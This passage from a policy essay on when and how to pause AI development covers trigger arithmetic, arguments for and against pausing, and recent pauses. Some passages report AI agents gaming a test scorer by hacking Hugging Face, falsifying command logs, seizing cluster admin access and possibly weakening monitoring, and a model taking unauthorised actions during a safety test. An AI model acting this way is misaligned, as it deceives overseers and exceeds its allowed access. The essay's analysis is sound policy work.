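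A drug also stays the same while people argue about it, so Vioxx was no more dangerous in 2004 than in 2000. AI time horizons, by contrast, double about every 3.6 months. They would grow by a factor of about 2.3 in the time between the first 737 MAX crash and the grounding. If the trend lasted, they would double 15 times in the time Merck took to withdraw Vioxx, and the model that caused the first warning would be long obsolete.

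None of these products could act to avoid withdrawal. Their makers sometimes could, and Merck's handling of its trials probably kept Vioxx on sale for longer, but the drug itself had the same effects whether or not a regulator was watching. For a model that deliberately switched off its monitoring, the past cases give only a lower limit on the detection lag, and computer espionage is a closer comparison. AI can also help people find problems, as it helped Hugging Face, but only if the AI they use is not hiding the same problem.

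## Choosing when to stop: now, at a trigger, or at the last moment

When people argue about whether to stop AI now or later, they usually mean halting the development of more capable models. That takes much longer than withdrawing a model, which a developer can do in an evening while still training a better one, so a halt has to be started correspondingly earlier.

### Where the trigger has to be

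If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a stop that takes L months. To finish before models reach a dangerous level, people have to start when models are at

**trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(L/d).**

L is the total stopping time, including the time before anyone notices that a model has reached the trigger. The table uses the current doubling time of about 3.6 months and a hypothetical danger that begins once models can do 40-hour tasks.

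| How people stop | Stopping time | Trigger as a share of the dangerous level | Trigger for a danger at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company halts its own training | 1 month | 82% | 33 hours |
| A government halts development in its own country | 6 months | About a third | 13 hours |
| Several countries negotiate a treaty | 2 years | About a hundredth | 24 minutes |
| Legislators act at California's pace | 34 months | About 1/700 | 3½ minutes |

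The first three stopping times are assumptions. The last is the time between the launch of ChatGPT and the passage of SB 53, California's transparency law. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* uses the same two dates to argue that nobody should count on legislators to produce stricter rules within a year.

In November the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours, so only the one-month stop could still begin in time. On the current trend, models passed the six-month trigger around the middle of 2026. If a two-year treaty process started today, models could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work, by the time it ended. Unless development slowed during the talks, the treaty could prevent only dangers that begin beyond that level.

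Stopping at the last moment means using the dangerous level itself as the trigger, which works only if L is zero. But each month cut from the stopping time lets development continue for another month at no extra risk, whatever the growth rate, so people who want to continue as long as possible have a lot to gain from preparing to stop.

### Uneven growth and unknown danger levels

The rule assumes steady growth. If each doubling instead takes 10% more or less time than the one before, the result changes little for a short stop but a great deal for a long one.

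| Growth | Trigger for a six-month stop | Trigger for a two-year stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 1/3.1 | 1/41 |
| Steady | 1/3.2 | 1/100 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 1/3.3 | 1/1,400 |

The figure of a hundredth is therefore only a rough guide. It is better evidence that a two-year process has to start very early than it is of exactly when the process has to start.

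Sudden jumps affect short stops too. If the next model might arrive seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did in hacking, a six-month stop needs 13 months of warning. Its trigger then drops from a third of the dangerous level to about a twelfth.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous. Suppose it lies somewhere between 40-hour and 400-hour tasks, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. At the current rate, models cross the range in 12 months. If a stop takes six months to complete and starts when models reach 40 hours, it ends halfway across, so there is a 50% chance that the danger already exists by then. To reduce that chance to 5%, the stop has to start when models can do 14-hour tasks. If the danger begins at 400 hours, development then ends more than 11 months earlier than necessary.

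The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this uncertainty is reason enough to stop now. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 km/h does not remove the danger when the edge could be anywhere, so the driver should stop. The comparison is fair about the uncertainty, but it leaves out competition. The driver loses only time by stopping, but if one company stops, a less careful one may reach the danger first.

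A trigger also has to be measurable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki lists four problems: companies' figures are hard to compare, perplexity is a poor guide to particular dangers, it doesn't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would presumably predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. The three support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing development.

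One alternative doesn't require a danger level. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Companies would move most of it from making models more capable to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. A cap like this can slow AI before anyone agrees on what is dangerous, but it doesn't help anyone decide when slowing down is no longer enough.

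### The case for stopping now

Katja Grace, known for surveying AI experts about the future, published a short argument in 2026 against people who want to pause AI at some point but not yet. She pointed out that nobody can stop development the moment they decide to, and that AI will keep getting more dangerous while they try. Her argument amounts to the trigger rule stated without numbers. She also thought that people cannot tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that by the time they are confident of the danger, it will be very late to start stopping development.

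Her most original argument is that a first pause would make a second one easier. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a first pause would show that it can be done. It would also leave institutions and experience that a second pause could use. On this view, pausing now would not use up goodwill that should be saved for later.

The pandemic is a mixed precedent for whether one pause would make the next easier. Governments learned to develop vaccines very quickly, but lockdowns left many people more hostile to such measures than before. Whether a first pause helps a second probably depends on whether people think the first was worth it. If researchers found no danger during a pause, and another country used the time to catch up, the next pause could easily be harder. A halt to training would be much less like a lockdown, though, because most people could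 keep using the models they already have and would hardly notice it.

Others who want to stop now argue that stopping will be harder once AI matches people at every kind of task, because by then a great deal of money will depend on continuing. Secret projects will also be harder to find if one person with a good model can do research that used to take a team of specialists. The main reason to expect the opposite is that if AI takes many people's jobs, voters may demand a halt that they would not support today.

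*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback, predicts that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right about the timing, a two-year treaty process would be useless by itself, and only measures that companies or single governments can take within weeks would help.

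The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the most developed version of this position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. So even this version of stopping now depends on what others do, and the initial pause is mainly meant to secure an agreement.

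### The case for waiting for a trigger

Under a conditional pause of the kind Schuett proposed, AI development continues until a model reaches the trigger. Until then, people keep the benefits of AI, and researchers can study more capable models, which probably resemble the dangerous ones more closely than today's do. A company may also find it easier to promise to stop at a level it hasn't reached than to give up a model it is training now.

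A developer with a short lead has a further reason to wait. If it is three months ahead of its rivals, it can do about three months of safety work before they catch up. It can do that work now or later, but each month would achieve more later, when the developer has better models to study and to help with the work.

But a model good enough to speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, perhaps by more, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. The developer would also have to recognise the right moment to stop while under great pressure to continue. It would be certain to lose money and position by stopping, and it could not prove the danger of continuing.

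Commitments made in advance do not always hold under that pressure. Anthropic dropped the safety buffer in its first policy after a year because it could not measure the buffer with confidence. That was a fair reason, but a developer will usually have learned things between setting a trigger and reaching it, and some of them will be reasons to move the trigger.

Amodei (2026) describes a looser condition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't check this condition because it depends on what the company's leaders believe. His firmer proposals for legislation would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary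 decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while risk measurement is so immature.

Most conditional proposals also require rivals to stop. A report summarised by Fudan University proposes that leading laboratories in several countries suspend work at the same time, if each can verify what the others are doing. The report argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. That may be true, but a joint pause then depends on verification as well as on recognising the trigger. If there is an 80% chance that people recognise the trigger in time and a 50% chance that verification is ready by then, and the two are independent, the chance of pausing in time is only 40%.

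### The case against planning on a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make disaster more likely, for three main reasons. Safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on current models, so a pause would leave them studying weak ones. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so AI might leap forward afterward. And research would move to countries and secret laboratories that care less about safety.

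Her argument about safety research was fairly strong at the time. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and she thought most of their theoretical work had led nowhere. But she was worried about a pause that would leave researchers stuck with GPT-4. Today's models can do a day's work or more and have already misbehaved in ways nobody fully understands, so a pause now would leave researchers with plenty to study for several years.

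The second reason depends on how long the pause lasts. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, so it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause. Over two years it would grow by a factor of only 1.7, and over six months by 1.15. Companies could also stockpile chips during a pause, which might add much more than that. Limiting data centres as well as training would reduce the problem, as would lifting the limits gradually.

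Her argument about rivals has held up best. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So if one company pauses, another will reach the same level within a few months, and if only the United States pauses, Chinese models will catch up within about a year. Open-weight models also follow within months, so a rival can spread a dangerous ability without being at the frontier.

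We can see how much depends on rivals from an example by Roger Dearnaley, who commented on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A company thinks AI will turn out well with a probability of 80% if the company builds it quickly, and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. If a pause that everybody joined would raise the chance to 90%, and q is the probability that the others join, the company should pause when

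**0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8,**

which means when q is above two thirds. A company that trusted its rivals as much as itself would use 80% in place of 60%, and would pause for any chance at all that the others would follow. The disagreement about pausing is therefore partly a disagreement about how much better each company is than its competitors, which companies are badly placed to judge.

Belrose also feared that any world authority strong enough to enforce a pause might become a permanent tyranny. This is a serious objection to an open-ended global ban, but a weaker one to a pause with an end date, or to an agreement between a few countries that inspect each other, as nuclear powers have done. If the danger remained when the agreement expired, though, governments would have to choose between extending it and letting it lapse.

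### Whether a warning will come, and whether people will act on it

Many people who would rather wait before stopping AI expect to learn when to stop from a warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it was a warning shot. She had expected to find a few agents stealing the answers to a test, but the agents already had a way to work out the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as saying that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

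Cotra expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. The July agents had some of what this would require. They falsified records of the commands they had run, and between 13 and 19 July they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Cotra is not sure that a warning this clear will come again, because later agents may hide their tracks better.

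Her percentage is a personal impression, not a measurement. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. The remaining distance may be much harder than the part they have covered. Still, she spent days with the records, and what she found was worse than she had expected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect much less from warnings. Their August 2025 essay *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted biological attack, developers might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against the next one. The essay compares this with Covid-19. Scientists still dispute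 whether the virus came from a laboratory, but even the possibility did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

The record before July supports them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a series of incidents over the previous nine months, nearly all of which people ignored. The first was in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used the company's coding tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations.

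The response to the Hugging Face attack was larger but came mostly from the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, and employees of the leading companies asked the US government for help slowing down. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

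The hotline and the audits could make a later stop faster, but neither stops anything. At the current rate, time horizons would have grown by about 55% during those 70 days. The toughest American action of the year, the order against Fable 5, came a month before the attack and concerned a jailbreak that many experts considered minor. Officials had a legal power ready to use in June, and a company head had complained to them directly, which together seem to have mattered more than how alarming the event was.

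A warning will lead to a stop only if it comes early enough, people recognise AI as the cause, they respond by restricting AI instead of building more of it, and somebody has a workable plan ready. If each of these has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 24%. The plan is the only one of the four that people fully control, and having it ready for certain would raise the chance only to about 34%, because the other three conditions would still have to be met.

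Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar conclusion from the September 11 attacks. The United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. People use a shock to do what they had already planned, so those who want an AI warning to lead to a halt have to plan the halt beforehand.

### Preparing a stop in advance

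In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter as asking the government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate pause. More than 1,100 people had signed within days, and nearly 1,400 by the time of Platformer's article in late August or soon after, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

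*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that people should lay the groundwork early, because otherwise they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who had long favoured rapid progress, said developers might have to slow down so that society had time to adapt.

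Critics replied that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors, that the letter was naive about China, and that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief lists these objections in *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) and thinks all of them have merit. The last is the most awkward for the companies. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. But a company doesn't need anyone's permission to build the tools for a later stop, such as audited records of how it uses its computers.

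Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the race to superintelligence, propose building an "off switch" first and then using it for a coordinated halt. The off switch would be the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development in every country. To build it, they say, governments would need to know where advanced AI chips are and what their owners use them for, monitor chip factories, inspect large data centres, and protect model weights from theft. MIRI has also drafted an international agreement along these lines.

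Some of these measures are useful even if no one ever orders a halt. A government that knows where the chips are can enforce its export controls better, and securing model weights makes them harder to steal. But the off switch could be misused, since whoever controls it could shut out competitors or political opponents. It would also become less effective over time if better methods let people train dangerous models with fewer chips.

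It is unclear how much preparation a national stop needs. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". A handful of companies do most of the AI development, and the government knows where they are. The Fable 5 order partly supports this, but it only restricted who could use two finished models. No government has tried to halt research, which would require deciding which experiments the halt covers and checking that companies had stopped running them.

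Preparation helps most with an international stop. If it cut a treaty process from two years to six months, the trigger would rise from about a hundredth of the dangerous level to about a third, and development could safely continue for another 18 months. A year's delay from a cap on computing power would also raise the trigger for the two-year process, to about a tenth. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent a takeover, and want people to use that time to agree on something more durable.

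### The pauses so far

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that two companies paused training after the incidents of July. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It initially assumed that it was in a simulation, and continued to assume this after encountering evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

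Both companies used the time to make changes. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a person. The company also now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

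The pauses show that leading developers can stop some training for weeks without a law or an agreement. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and neither lasted long. At the current rate, even a complete two-week halt would delay only about 9% growth in time horizons, and these halts were partial.

Anthropic's next pause was different because no incident prompted it. The company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models. In November it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in such a close race. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably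 expose a fake pause. An audited disclosure of the kind Larsen and Dean propose would be better evidence of whether the pause was real than either comment.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. The same forecasters' model gives much larger effects if a company applies a waiting period like Anthropic's 14-day experiment to every new AI model. Amodei wants the law to require waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the forecasters' model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

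| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
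| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they do not confirm each other, and they describe a period of rapid progress that nobody has seen. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact figures. Delaying one step of development while everything else continues gains very little time. Repeating a delay for every model gains more, and taking away most of the computing power gains the most.

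Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods delay progress less than one might hope because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. Because the longer wait added less delay per day than the shorter one, a full year of delay would probably require a wait of six months or more for every new model.

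A short delay can still be worthwhile if people use it well. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal before January, its next model will be safer from theft from the start, even if the delay barely slowed AI as a whole. A company that pauses to fix something should therefore say what it plans to fix and later show that it did. But delaying pretraining by six weeks gives governments little extra time to act.
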